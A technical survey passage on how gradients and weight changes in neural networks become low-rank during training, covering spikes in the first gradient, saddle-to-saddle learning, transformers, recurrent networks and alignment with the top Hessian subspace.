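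When ν is between ¼ and ½, the second strong direction may or may not appear. With tanh, φ″ averages to zero over symmetric inputs, so the estimate for S₂ is zero. Sonthalia and colleagues plot two examples at ν = 3/8, one with SiLU and one with softplus, and both start from weights tilted towards q. The tilt gives each unit a component of about 0.19 along q, compared with 0.03 for random weights. The strong direction then contributes about twice as much to each unit's input as the background does, which makes these examples more like the large-ν case than an ordinary random start.

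A fast-decaying background also weakens the result. For random weights, the theorem guarantees that S₁ stands out from E only if ν + α/2 is less than ½, that is, only if the background contributes more than q to a typical unit's input. Above ν = ½, the theorem no longer requires a smooth activation or weights that are independent of the data. Simulations at ν = ¾ gave a dominant direction along q even when the starting weights were perpendicular to q or were multiplied by the data.

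A large gradient component along q can turn weights towards q or away from it. In the estimate for S₂, the sign depends on aᵢ, so one step enlarges the q component of some units and shrinks that of others. This may partly explain why earlier findings conflict. Ba and colleagues, in a 2023 paper on low-dimensional structure in data, found that when q is aligned with the target's direction, the gradient follows q and the network learns efficiently. But Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues showed in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023) that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, can leave the weights nearly perpendicular to q even when q is exactly the target's direction.

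### Why ReLU weakens the residual part

When the strong direction dominates a ReLU unit's input, the unit is on for nearly all examples where z has one sign and off for the rest. Sonthalia and colleagues prove a version of this for random weights when 2ν > 1 − α. The units then fall into two groups, one active for positive z and the other for negative z. All units in a group are active on the same half of the data, so their gradients are multiples of a single vector, and the whole gradient has rank close to two.

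The remainder of the slope is then as large as its mean and no longer scattered, so E is about as large as S₁ and the residual part doesn't stand out. In a simulation with ν = 1/8 and α = 5/9, the residual part was much weaker relative to the rest of the gradient with ReLU than with ELU, SiLU or softplus. Those values don't meet the condition, since 2ν = 0.25 and 1 − α ≈ 0.44, so the weaker residual part is more likely due to the scattered tail that ReLU gives any gradient.

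### Two ways to scale the network

S₁ depends on the residuals r, whose initial values depend on γ. Under mean-field scaling, γ = 1/m, so the initial outputs are close to zero, as in the previous section's networks, and for squared error r is close to −y. Under neural-tangent-kernel (NTK) scaling, γ = 1/√m, so the initial outputs are of order one and r is a mixture of the labels and the network's random initial function. NTK scaling is named after a theory in which the weights of a very wide network hardly move, so the network behaves like a kernel method.

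Sonthalia and colleagues compared mean-field and NTK scaling on evenly spread inputs, using a ReLU network and the target sigmoid(ωᵀx) plus noise. Under mean-field scaling, the gradient's leading direction matched both Xr and Xy. Under NTK scaling, it matched Xr but differed clearly from Xy and from ω. A rough estimate suggests that this is because much of the first NTK step goes into cancelling the random starting function, whose linear part has length ½, compared with about 0.2 for the sigmoid target if ω has length one.

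On this basis, Sonthalia and colleagues call the prediction of Moniri and colleagues erroneous, because they read it as a claim that the leading direction under NTK scaling aligns with Xy and ω. But Moniri and colleagues initialize each output weight as 1/√m times a random number of variance 1/m, so a typical weight has size 1/m. This is the mean-field scaling, for which Xy is the correct direction. Both results appear to be right for their own settings, and the dispute is over which scaling Moniri and colleagues used.

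Moniri and colleagues also predict only a partial match with ω. Writing b for the strength of the target's linear part, ‖y‖² for its mean square and s² for the variance of the label noise, the cosine is

b / √(b² + (d/n)(‖y‖² + s²)).

For a sigmoid target with two examples per input dimension, as in the disputed test, and noise of variance 1, this comes to about 0.25, so a weak match with ω is not evidence against them. Their simulations suggest that the direction is useful despite the noise. The simulations used two targets with the same linear part and total variance. The remaining variance came from noise in one target and from a quadratic term in the other. The errors for the two targets fell together as the learning rate rose to about n^¼, then separated at higher rates as the network began to fit the quadratic term.

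The scaling also affects later steps. Sonthalia and colleagues trained sigmoid networks from identical starting weights on the same evenly spread data, resetting each wᵢ to length one after every step. The leading gradient direction stayed nearly constant throughout training under mean-field scaling but turned considerably under NTK scaling, and the two sets of weights drifted apart. They attribute this to the residuals, which keep the mean-field gradient roughly along Xy but change the NTK gradient as the fit changes. The learning rate may also matter. They set it to 1/γ in both cases, so for the same residuals, one step changes the NTK network's outputs about √m times as much as the mean-field network's.

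When the data has a strong direction, the gradient's leading direction can switch during training. In mean-field tanh networks, this leading direction lay along the residual part when ν was small and along q when ν was large. At an intermediate value of ν, it began along the residual part and later moved to q, while the training loss fell smoothly throughout. Sonthalia and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they found that the smallest average slope among the units seemed to decline at ν = 7/16. A falling average slope shrinks S₁ and S₁₂, which are proportional to it, without directly shrinking S₂.

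### Weight decay, input noise and a Jacobian penalty

Weight decay adds λW to the gradient, and when the weights are random, this matrix has many singular values of similar size. It can't mask either the residual part or S₂ if λ times the largest singular value of W is far below γ√m, and it masks both if that product is far above γ√m n^ν. In between, it can mask the residual part while a strong S₂ remains visible. Since γ√m is 1 under NTK scaling and 1/√m under mean-field scaling, a mean-field network with 1,250 units reaches these thresholds at about 1/35 of the weight decay that an NTK network needs.

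Adding random noise to the inputs without changing the labels favours the residual part, because it strengthens the background and makes each unit's slope depend less on z. In a ReLU simulation with ν = 1/8 and α = 8/9, noise of variance 0.25 per dimension recovered a residual part that had been lost in the rest of the spectrum. Over 1,000 dimensions, this noise adds 250 to a total variance of about 16, although Sonthalia and colleagues describe it as small. Most of the recovered direction is probably the added noise weighted by the errors, so a stronger residual part doesn't necessarily mean that the network learns more about the target from the step.

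The Jacobian penalty has the opposite effect. It penalises the squared sensitivity of the outputs to the first-layer weights, and its gradient depends on the inputs and the activation's slopes but not on the labels. The penalty therefore adds a rank-one part along q and a scattered part from the background, both of which grow with the penalty's strength. S₁ keeps its size but becomes harder to distinguish. In a sigmoid network at ν = 3/8, a penalty of strength 100 left the strong data direction dominant.

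### Tests on images

Sonthalia and colleagues calculated gradients for 1,000 images from each of two data sets. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, they estimated ν at about 0.78, and the gradient lay mainly along the strong data direction, as the theory predicts for ν above ½. For CIFAR-10, they first used ResNet-18, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to convert each image into 512 numbers. They estimated ν at about 0.36 and α at about 0.6 for this data, and the residual part dominated.

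The regularisers shifted the balance in the expected directions, but only at extreme strengths. Noise of variance 100 made the residual part more prominent on MNIST, where pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so have variance of at most ¼. On CIFAR-10, a Jacobian penalty of strength 100,000 suppressed the residual part and made the data direction more prominent.

The estimates of ν connect these tests to the theory only weakly. The exponent describes how the strong direction grows with n, so it can't be determined from a single sample size. The MNIST value is also too large to take literally. It implies a standard deviation of 1,000^0.784, or about 225, but the standard deviation of 784 such pixels can't exceed 14 in any direction. If 225 is instead the largest singular value of the data matrix, which is about √1,000 times the standard deviation, ν would be 0.28 and MNIST would fall in the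 middle range. For CIFAR-10, ν + α/2 is about 0.66, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the residual part that appeared.

Both data sets also have more examples than dimensions, whereas the theorems assume fewer. So does the test behind the dispute over alignment. The theorems assume Gaussian inputs and a network with two layers and one output. For a classifier with K outputs, splitting the gradient in the same way would give a residual part of rank up to K and still only one direction from q, so the first gradient could have up to K + 1 strong directions.

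## Small starting weights: learning directions one after another

A low-rank gradient limits what one step can change, but the strong directions can differ from one step to the next. When a linear network starts from small weights, it learns the target's strongest direction first and the weaker ones later, often with long pauses in between. Most gradients along the way are close to rank one, but the total change in the weights has higher rank.

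### How fast one direction grows

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case for a network with two weight matrices, f(x) = W₂W₁x, trained on whitened inputs with squared error. The target matrix Φ = YXᵀ is a sum of rank-one pieces s·qpᵀ, where p is an input direction, q is an output direction and s is the strength of the piece. To reproduce a piece, W₁ has to map p to some direction h among the hidden units, and W₂ has to map h to q.

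Suppose the starting weights already do this weakly, so that W₁p = ah and W₂h = bq, and that each piece has its own h, perpendicular to the others. The network then reproduces the piece with strength u = ab, and the remaining error is s − u. The gradient of W₁ is −W₂ᵀ(Φ − W₂W₁), and this piece's share of it is −b(s − u)hpᵀ. The matching share for W₂ is −a(s − u)qhᵀ. Gradient descent therefore leaves p, h and q alone and changes only the two numbers a and b:

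τ da/dt = b(s − u)
τ db/dt = a(s − u)

Here t counts steps and τ is 1/η, the inverse of the learning rate. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The factor s − u slows learning near the end, as the error runs out. The factor u slows it at the beginning, and it appears because each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix. While u is small, it grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(2st/τ). Integrating the equation gives the time that u needs to rise from u₀ to any later value:

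t = (τ/2s) · ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ].

If two pieces with strengths 4 and 1 both start at u₀ = 0.001, the stronger reaches 90% of its target after 1.3τ and the weaker after 4.6τ. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is 131 and 455 steps. When the stronger piece reaches 90%, the weaker is still at 1.4% of its target.

Random starting weights aren't aligned this way, so Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations. Their task had 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 features that followed a five-level tree of categories. The formula came reasonably close to the learning curves of a linear network with small random weights and those of a network with tanh units, although Saxe and colleagues expected the tanh result to depend on the task. Small random weights work because exponential growth along the strongest direction soon outweighs everything else in the starting weights. The order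 in which directions are learned depends on the optimiser, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes work in which Muon learned common and rare patterns more evenly.

### A gradient that changes direction

In the two-piece example, the gradient of W₁ has two singular values, one for each piece, equal to √u(s − u) with that piece's u and s. The table shows how they change during training.

| Time | Strength learned (target 4) | Strength learned (target 1) | Gradient along the stronger piece | Gradient along the weaker piece |
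|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.126 | 0.032 |
| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.00 | 0.085 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.052 | 0.004 | 0.216 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.288 | below 0.001 | 0.382 |
| 5τ | 4.00 | 0.957 | below 0.001 | 0.042 |

At each of these times, one direction holds at least 94% of the gradient's squared size. But the leading direction switches at about 1.5τ, when the two directions are briefly equally strong. The finished W₁ has singular values of 2 and 1, so its accumulated change has rank two. A network trained only along the leading direction of the first gradient would have learned the stronger piece and never the weaker one.

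The network learns a target with more pieces in the same way, one strength after another. When the starting weights are orthogonal and unrelated to the target, learning stays inside the fixed subspace of 2r directions described earlier, and the strengths of the pieces largely determine the order in which the network learns them there.

The loss also falls in stages. It starts at 8.5, drops to about 0.5 by 1.4τ, is still 0.45 at 2τ, and falls below 0.001 by 5τ. It plateaus in the middle because the gradient becomes small. The gradient would be exactly zero if the network had learned the stronger piece perfectly and had no weight on the weaker one, or if all its weights were zero. Neither point is a minimum, since the loss falls as soon as a and b both grow for a missing piece. These are called saddle points, and gradient descent moves slowly near them.

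The plateau's length depends on the logarithm of the starting size. With u₀ at one millionth instead of one thousandth, the two pieces reach 90% at 2.2τ and 8.0τ. Saxe and colleagues note that every local minimum of this loss is global, so training can slow down near saddles but can't get stuck in a poor minimum.

Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle or incremental learning. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular training data. It describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

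### Plateaus from the data and plateaus from the start

Plateaus in two-layer networks can have two different causes, as Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) show in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. The cause depends on how a hidden unit's output varies with the unit's input weights.

If the output is proportional to those weights, as in a linear network, all the units grow along the same directions, at speeds set by the singular values of the target. The plateaus then come from the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the weights start at a random size ε, then by the time they reach a size of order one along the strongest direction, they are only about

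ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

along the next, where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest distinct strengths. For the example with strengths 4 and 1, where each weight starts at √0.001, this gives 0.075. The exact solution gives 0.086 at time τ. If the two strengths were equal, the directions would grow together and there would be no plateau between them.

In self-attention, by contrast, the plateaus come from the starting weights. An attention head, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens, multiplies two sets of its own weights together, so its output depends on them quadratically. The simplest equation with this kind of growth is dv/dt = v², whose solution is v = 1/(1/v₀ − t). Suppose two heads start at v = 0.010 and v = 0.005. When the first reaches 1, at t = 99, the second has only reached 0.0099. A small random advantage has grown to about a hundredfold, whereas if both heads had grown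 exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed at two to one.

Zhang and colleagues describe the weights as low-rank in the linear case and sparse in the quadratic one. But a sparse matrix with only one large row is also nearly rank one, so measuring the rank can't distinguish the two cases. In the linear case many units share a direction, while in the quadratic case one unit has grown and the rest are still close to zero.

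The two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested on linear networks and on linear self-attention, a version of attention without the usual softmax normalisation:

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More hidden units or heads | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Equal singular values in the data | Only the initial plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |

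More heads shorten the plateaus because the largest random starting values then lie closer together.

Small starting weights are not strictly necessary for a network to learn directions one after another. If all the units of a linear network start with input and output weights that are multiples of one shared pattern, they stay that way throughout training. Zhang and colleagues started networks with large low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation. The loss fell quickly at first and then went through plateaus, even though training had begun far from any saddle.

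Training that starts out low-rank doesn't necessarily continue in stages either. In a tanh network, small weights first line up along one direction, so the weights of different units are proportional. As the weights grow, the curvature of tanh means they no longer have to stay proportional. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect that tanh networks generally don't move from saddle to saddle.

### Gradual rank increase in transformers

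In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023), Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues studied the four weight matrices of an attention head. The product W_K W_Qᵀ scores how relevant one token is to another, and the product of W_V and W_O determines what information passes between them. Their theorem covers heads in which all four matrices are diagonal. Each diagonal entry of either product is then two weights multiplied together, so it grows by the same mechanism as u = ab.

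Suppose the weights start at a small size α, and let g be the rate at which the loss falls as an entry increases. While g is roughly constant, the two weights whose product is the entry grow as e^(|g|t), so they take a time of about ln(1/α)/|g| to reach a size of order one. The entry with the largest |g| gets there first. The network then settles near a new stationary point, in a time that doesn't depend on α. This changes g for the other entries, and another wait begins, with those entries starting from the sizes they have already reached. Each stage adds at most one non-zero entry, which raises the rank of one product in one head by at most one.

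The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps, smooth activation functions and no ties between entries. It also requires each stage to end at a stable stationary point. This rules out cross-entropy without an added penalty, because the weights may grow forever without one. The biggest restriction is that the matrices must be diagonal. Their singular directions lie along the coordinate axes from the start, so the theorem explains when directions become active but not how a network learns them.

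Boix-Adserà and colleagues dropped all these restrictions in their experiments. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They used ordinary matrices, cross-entropy and Adam, and trained every layer. They tracked the stable rank of the accumulated change in the two products, averaged over the heads in a layer. This rank rose gradually during training and stayed low compared with the spectrum of the starting weights. It rose more clearly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

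The stable rank can be low just because one singular value is very large, so the rise is better evidence that new directions appeared than the low value is that they were absent. The architecture also limits the rank. In the vision transformer where Boix-Adserà and colleagues varied the starting scale, each head worked with 128 dimensions out of 512. The change in a product is the difference of two matrices of rank at most 128, so its rank could not exceed 256.

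In that network, which had six layers with eight heads each, smaller starting weights lowered the stable rank of the changes and made the stages more distinct. At the default scale, the changes were still visibly low-rank, but Boix-Adserà and colleagues found the step-by-step pattern less pronounced.

### Low-rank changes in recurrent networks

The numbers are clearer for recurrent networks, because researchers have tested how many directions the trained network needs. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues trained networks of 256 tanh units on three neuroscience tasks (*The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, 2020). The recurrent matrix started with random entries of variance g²/256, so g = 0 means no starting connections and g = 0.9 is an ordinary random start. After training with Adam, they kept the starting matrix, reduced the change made by training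 to its top R singular components, and measured the loss again.

With g = 0, the loss fell to about zero at these ranks:

- Rank 2 for remembering the sign of the latest pulse on each of two channels.
- Rank 4 for judging one of two noisy signals, with a separate input to indicate which one.
- Rank 6 for comparing the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay.

With random starting connections, 2 to 10 pieces were enough to bring the loss below 5% of its initial value. The number rose with g on the memory task and changed less on the other two. So the change was still low-rank with ordinary starting weights.

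Schuessler and colleagues explain this with a linear recurrent network that has one constant input, which enters through a vector m, and one output, which a vector w reads out. At the end of a long trial the output is z = wᵀ(I − W)⁻¹m. If the target output is ẑ and the initial output is about zero, the first weight change is proportional to

ẑ · (Bᵀw)(mᵀBᵀ), where B = (I − W₀)⁻¹.

This is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one even though W₀ has full rank. The random start rotates and stretches the two vectors but doesn't add a third. Later steps bring in new combinations, but the second singular value of the accumulated change grows only with the cube of the training time, while the first grows in proportion to it, so training ends before the second one matters. In simulations with 1,024 units, truncating the change to rank one didn't increase the loss.

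Unlike the order in the Saxe equation, this order arises because some terms in the gradient appear only after others have changed the weights. The target can't set it, because there is only one input–output pair to learn.

The random start also speeds up learning. To a first approximation, it multiplies the learning time by (1 − g²)² and the size of the weight change by 1 − g². At g = 0.6, the network needs 41% of the time and a change 64% as large. But the change depends on the particular starting matrix. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ after training but kept the learned change, performance dropped sharply on all three tasks, except where W₀ was very weak.

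They found a similar result outside neuroscience, in a two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control its memory) that classified the sentiment of film reviews. When they truncated the change in each weight matrix to rank 10, the network kept its full accuracy. When they truncated the whole weight matrices instead, it needed more than half of its 256 dimensions to come close. The change in a weight matrix can therefore be low-rank even if the final matrix isn't.

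Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick (2023), in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, point out that Schuessler and colleagues' proof assumes an infinitely large linear network that has settled into a steady state. They derive rank bounds for finite nonlinear networks that are still changing. They also show that, in a recurrent network they trained on a reaching task, a few fixed rank-one matrices with strengths that vary over time can describe the weights at every stage of training. Such a training path has few dimensions, and each of its directions has low rank, unlike the paths of Xu's transformers, whose directions had high rank.

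Pellegrino and colleagues also fitted this kind of model to recordings from the motor cortex of a macaque that was learning to reach against a force. A model with five components predicted held-out activity about as well as one with unrestricted weights. But allowing the weights to change at all improved the explained variance by only about 5%, so this is a limited test of how the brain learns.

### What survives ordinary starting weights

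In the Saxe equation, larger starting weights make the stages overlap more. If both pieces start at u₀ = 0.5, the stronger one reaches 90% of its final value after 0.5τ. By then the weaker one has reached 0.74, about halfway from 0.5 to its final value of 1. Zhang and colleagues saw the same gradual change in simulations. At intermediate scales the plateaus were less pronounced, but the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

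Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InRank*, try to preserve the theory by applying it to the accumulated change in the weights instead of the weights themselves. For a linear network with two weight matrices, each singular value of the change follows the Saxe solution minus u₀. They present this as a result for any orthogonal starting weights, which is too broad. The proof doesn't need small weights and allows an arbitrary rotation among the hidden units, but it still requires the outer directions to match the target's singular vectors. For the stages to be clearly separate, s must still be much larger than u₀.

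Their experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In a two-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the singular values of the accumulated change in the weights emerged gradually, the strongest first, under three standard kinds of starting weights. Zhao and colleagues then trained GPT-2 models with a method that holds the change in each feedforward matrix to a low rank and raises that rank when the existing directions account for too little of the spectrum. The average rank was 254 out of 768 in the smallest model and 312 out of 1,280 in the largest. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 19.6 with this method and 19.3 with ordinary training in the smallest model, and 20.4 and 20.9 respectively in the largest. These ranks were enough for good performance, but the method imposed them, so they don't show what rank the changes have in ordinary training. They are also far larger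 than the handful of directions in the recurrent networks.

Another approach is to watch for spikes in the weights. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solve this for a single linear layer with N outputs and D inputs that learns a rank-one target Φ of strength 1 from unlimited data. After t steps the weights are

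W_t = (1 − η)^t W₀ + [1 − (1 − η)^t] Φ.

The random part shrinks while the target part grows. If the starting entries have variance σ²/D, a spike separates from the random singular values at

t = ln(1 + σ(N/D)^¼) / (−ln(1 − η)).

With half as many outputs as inputs and a learning rate of 0.1, the spike appears at the sixth step for σ = 1 and at the first step for σ = 0.1. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with tanh and ReLU, and signs of it in deep networks trained on real data.

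The gradient in this model is not low-rank at ordinary starting sizes. With 100 outputs and σ = 1, the squared size of W₀ is about 100 and the target's is 1, so the target contributes about 1% of the first gradient's squared size. The spike becomes visible largely because gradient descent shrinks the random part.

Spikes can also appear in sequence when learning doesn't happen in stages. A single layer has no factor u in its equation, so every direction covers the same fraction of its remaining distance at each step. But a stronger direction rises above the random background sooner. By the same formula, with σ = 1, a target direction of strength 4 would produce a spike at the second step, and a direction of strength 1 would produce one at the sixth.

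A spike also doesn't always mean that the network has learned something, or that it will retain what it learned. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) describes spikes that SGD creates in directions perpendicular to the target, which carry no information about it. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) shows that in a linear model, a genuine spike can fall back among the random singular values as the network overfits.

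With ordinary starting weights, how much of the spectrum changes during training appears to depend heavily on the number of outputs. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A few spikes separated from the random part of the spectrum, which stayed in place, and they developed similarly at widths from 256 to 2,048. But training reshaped the whole spectrum on ImageNet, which has many more classes, and in GPT language models, which have one output for every token in the vocabulary.

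## Image classifiers trained inside chosen subspaces

Counting the spikes in a weight matrix gives the number of directions for one layer at a time. Other researchers put all the weights of a network into one long vector θ, so that the gradient g is a vector too. They study how many directions training needs in this much larger space by confining each training step to a chosen subspace. In tests on small image classifiers, ten directions held about 90% of the gradient's squared length but were useless for further training. In other tests, a few hundred random directions were enough to reach good accuracy, although they held less than 1% of the squared length.

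### The Hessian and its top subspace

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with entries ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. A small change s in the weights changes the gradient by about Hs. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. In a classifier with k classes, about k eigenvalues usually become much larger than the rest, most of which are close to zero. The eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues span the top Hessian subspace.

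Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient lies in this subspace. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 100 units and about 90,000 weights, to classify MNIST digits using SGD with batches of 64. Before training, the top 20 eigenvectors accounted for 20% of the squared length of the full-data gradient. After 50 steps they accounted for 94%, with 93 percentage points coming from the first ten. The share also rose to nearly 100% in a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

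For other settings they used a measure that needs less compute, the cosine between the gradient g and Hg, where H is the Hessian. If the top eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this cosine is the square root of the top subspace's share of the gradient's squared norm. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.99 late in training, including with Adam, random labels and a regression task.

After about 100 steps, the span of the top ten eigenvectors stays largely the same for the rest of the measured run, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotate quickly within it. The span of the next ten soon drifts away. When Gur-Ari and colleagues varied the number of eigenvectors, the stability of their span was roughly constant up to nine, the number of classes minus one (K − 1), and fell from ten onwards. The rank limit on the first gradient with cross-entropy is also K − 1, but they don't establish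 whether the drop in stability has the same cause. The number of large eigenvalues depends on the task, and only two remained when they relabelled the digits as odd or even.

A gradient that aligns with the top subspace does not necessarily have low matrix rank. The top eigenvector in the MNIST network had sizeable entries in every layer, and reshaping such a vector into weight matrices could give matrices of any rank. The gradient of the layer that learned to copy its input, for example, had full rank.

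### A case where all learning is in the top subspace

Gur-Ari and colleagues illustrate their finding with a problem they can solve exactly. Each of two classes consists of a single point, μ₁ or μ₂, and these are perpendicular vectors of length one. The model has no hidden layer. It gives an input x the scores θ₁·x and θ₂·x, and it trains on cross-entropy. The loss is

L = ½ log(1 + e^(−a)) + ½ log(1 + e^(−b)),

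where a = (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and b = (θ₂ − θ₁)·μ₂ are the margins by which the correct class wins. With d inputs there are 2d weights, but the loss depends only on these two numbers, so the other 2d − 2 directions are exactly flat. The gradient can never leave the remaining two.

Late in training, after t small steps, both margins are about log(ηt). The gradient for θ₁ is then

(μ₂ − μ₁)/(2ηt),

and the gradient for θ₂ is its opposite. (The printed version has a factor of 2 in place of ½, a slip in the last line of the derivation.) Both top eigenvalues are 1/(ηt). Written as a matrix with two rows, this gradient also has rank one. In simulations with a little noise around the class centres, the flat directions gained small curvatures, and the gradient still moved into the top subspace.

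In *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) proved a related result about where the weights lie, rather than the gradient, when the classes are noisy. Each input is the fixed mean of one of k classes plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each of d coordinates, and SGD with weight decay uses a new example at every step. After a number of steps proportional to d, each class's weight vector lies almost entirely in the span of the top k eigenvectors of its own block of the Hessian. Both the weights and those eigenvectors lie close to the span of the k class means, with an error of order σ². In their simulation with ten classes and 1,000 inputs, the alignment rose quickly to nearly 1, even though the noise in a typical input was ten times as long as the class mean.

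The second case needs a two-layer network because one class has clusters at μ and −μ and the other at ν and −ν, so no linear classifier can separate them. The weights of each hidden unit settle into the plane of μ and ν, and the output-layer weights settle into a four-dimensional subspace, with one direction for each cluster. If the hidden layer is wide, the four corresponding large eigenvalues separate from the rest only during training. From some random starts, SGD ends with a poor classifier that misses one or more clusters. Fewer large eigenvalues then appear, and the weights align just as closely with the resulting smaller subspace, so alignment alone doesn't show that the network has learned the task.

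The large eigenvalues also occur away from the path that SGD takes. *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) proves that, when the noise is small enough, every point in weight space has at least one large eigenvalue, for any ratio of examples to dimensions.

These models have only the class means to learn, but a real network can also have low-curvature directions along which the loss still decreases. Gur-Ari and colleagues argued that a small step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so a step using only the gradient's projection onto the top subspace should do nearly as well as a full one. They didn't train with the projected gradient, and noted that doing so might change the course of training.

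### The projection test

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran the experiment. They trained a multilayer perceptron on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer on 1,000 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Once a running average of ‖g_top‖/‖g‖ passed 0.95, which corresponds to about 90% of the squared length, they continued training in one of three ways:

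- Ordinary SGD.
- SGD with every step projected onto the top subspace, which they recomputed each time.
- SGD with the top component removed from every step.

When the updates kept only the top component, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. Removing that component left the loss falling about as fast as under ordinary SGD, even though it made up most of each step. Training was far from complete at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

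The failure is consistent with the success of Xu and colleagues' width-20 networks, because those networks still had about 40,000 free parameters, whereas training in a ten-dimensional subspace of weight space leaves only ten.

### How a gradient can be large without making progress

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that has only two weights,

L = ½(1000x² + y²).

This is a narrow valley, steep along x and nearly flat along y. To imitate SGD, each step randomly uses L + 100xy or L − 100xy, which average to L. The learning rate is 0.0001.

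Without the randomness, each step shrinks x by 10% and y by only 0.01%. After 100 steps, x is practically zero and the gradient points almost entirely along y. With the randomness, each step also pushes x by ±0.01y. These pushes balance the 10% shrinkage when x is typically about 0.023y from the valley floor. The slope in the x direction is 1,000 times this displacement, or about 23y, while the slope along the valley is only y. The x direction therefore accounts for 99.8% of the gradient's squared length.

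Steps along x make no net progress, because the random push raises the loss by as much, on average, as each step lowers it. The estimate η‖g‖² ignores curvature and so omits this increase. It predicts that each step along x lowers the loss by about 0.053y², over 500 times the gain along y. The gain along y is only 0.0001y² per step, but nothing cancels it. If a projection keeps only the x component, the weights jitter across the valley and never move down it.

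There is good evidence for this explanation in real networks. When Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the gradient's alignment with the top subspace dropped to nearly zero almost at once. When they switched another run from full-batch descent to SGD, alignment jumped to nearly 1. The two methods otherwise followed almost the same path through weight space. Smaller batches or added noise increased the alignment.

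Full-batch descent can also produce alignment if the learning rate η is large. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the displacement from the valley floor by 1 − ηλ. In many networks the largest curvature grows during training until it reaches about 2/η, where this factor is −1 and each step lands on the opposite side of the valley. Researchers call this the edge of stability. In the MNIST network with η = 0.1, the largest curvature levelled off near 20, and the gradient moved into the top subspace at the same time. Keeping only the gradient's component in that subspace again stopped progress, and removing that component did no harm.

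Momentum and Adam both reduce the share of the step that lies in the top subspace. Song and colleagues measured the ratio of how far the optimiser moves along each part of the gradient to that part's size. For plain gradient descent, this ratio is the learning rate. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 full-batch steps of training the transformer.

| Optimiser | Effective rate in the top subspace | Effective rate in all other directions |
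|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| With momentum | 0.0070 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.467 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.66 |

Momentum of 0.9 can amplify a constant push up to tenfold, while pushes that keep changing sign mostly cancel. Its effect on the two rates therefore roughly matches the valley picture. The rate outside the top subspace also tracked how fast the loss fell. Projecting either optimiser's updates onto the top subspace still stopped progress.

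### When the top component helps

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out for quadratic losses which step sizes make a projected update useful. Along a single direction with curvature λ, displacement c and gradient noise of variance κ², the expected change in the loss is

−η(λc)² + ½λη²(λ²c² + κ²).

It is negative only if

η < 2λc² / (λ²c² + κ²).

In the valley example, at the typical displacement, this limit is 0.0001 for x (across the valley) and about 0.3 for y (along it). The limit for x equals the learning rate because SGD moves away from the valley floor until the pull back towards it just offsets the noise. Closer to the floor, the limit is lower, so a step along x raises the expected loss. At learning rates between the two limits, which differ by a factor of about 3,000, steps along the valley lower the expected loss and steps across it raise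 it.

Deng and colleagues also prove that, from a distant starting point and at a constant learning rate, alignment first falls and later settles at a high level. With equal noise in all directions and small steps, this level is the top eigenvalues' share of the sum of all eigenvalues. The initial fall doesn't match the MNIST network of Gur-Ari and colleagues, where alignment started low. This is probably because a quadratic loss has fixed steep directions, so a distant starting point gives a large gradient along them, whereas a network's steep directions take shape during training. The proofs about alignment also assume that the top subspace is a fixed fraction of the whole space, not ten directions out of 90,000. The one-step condition needs neither assumption.

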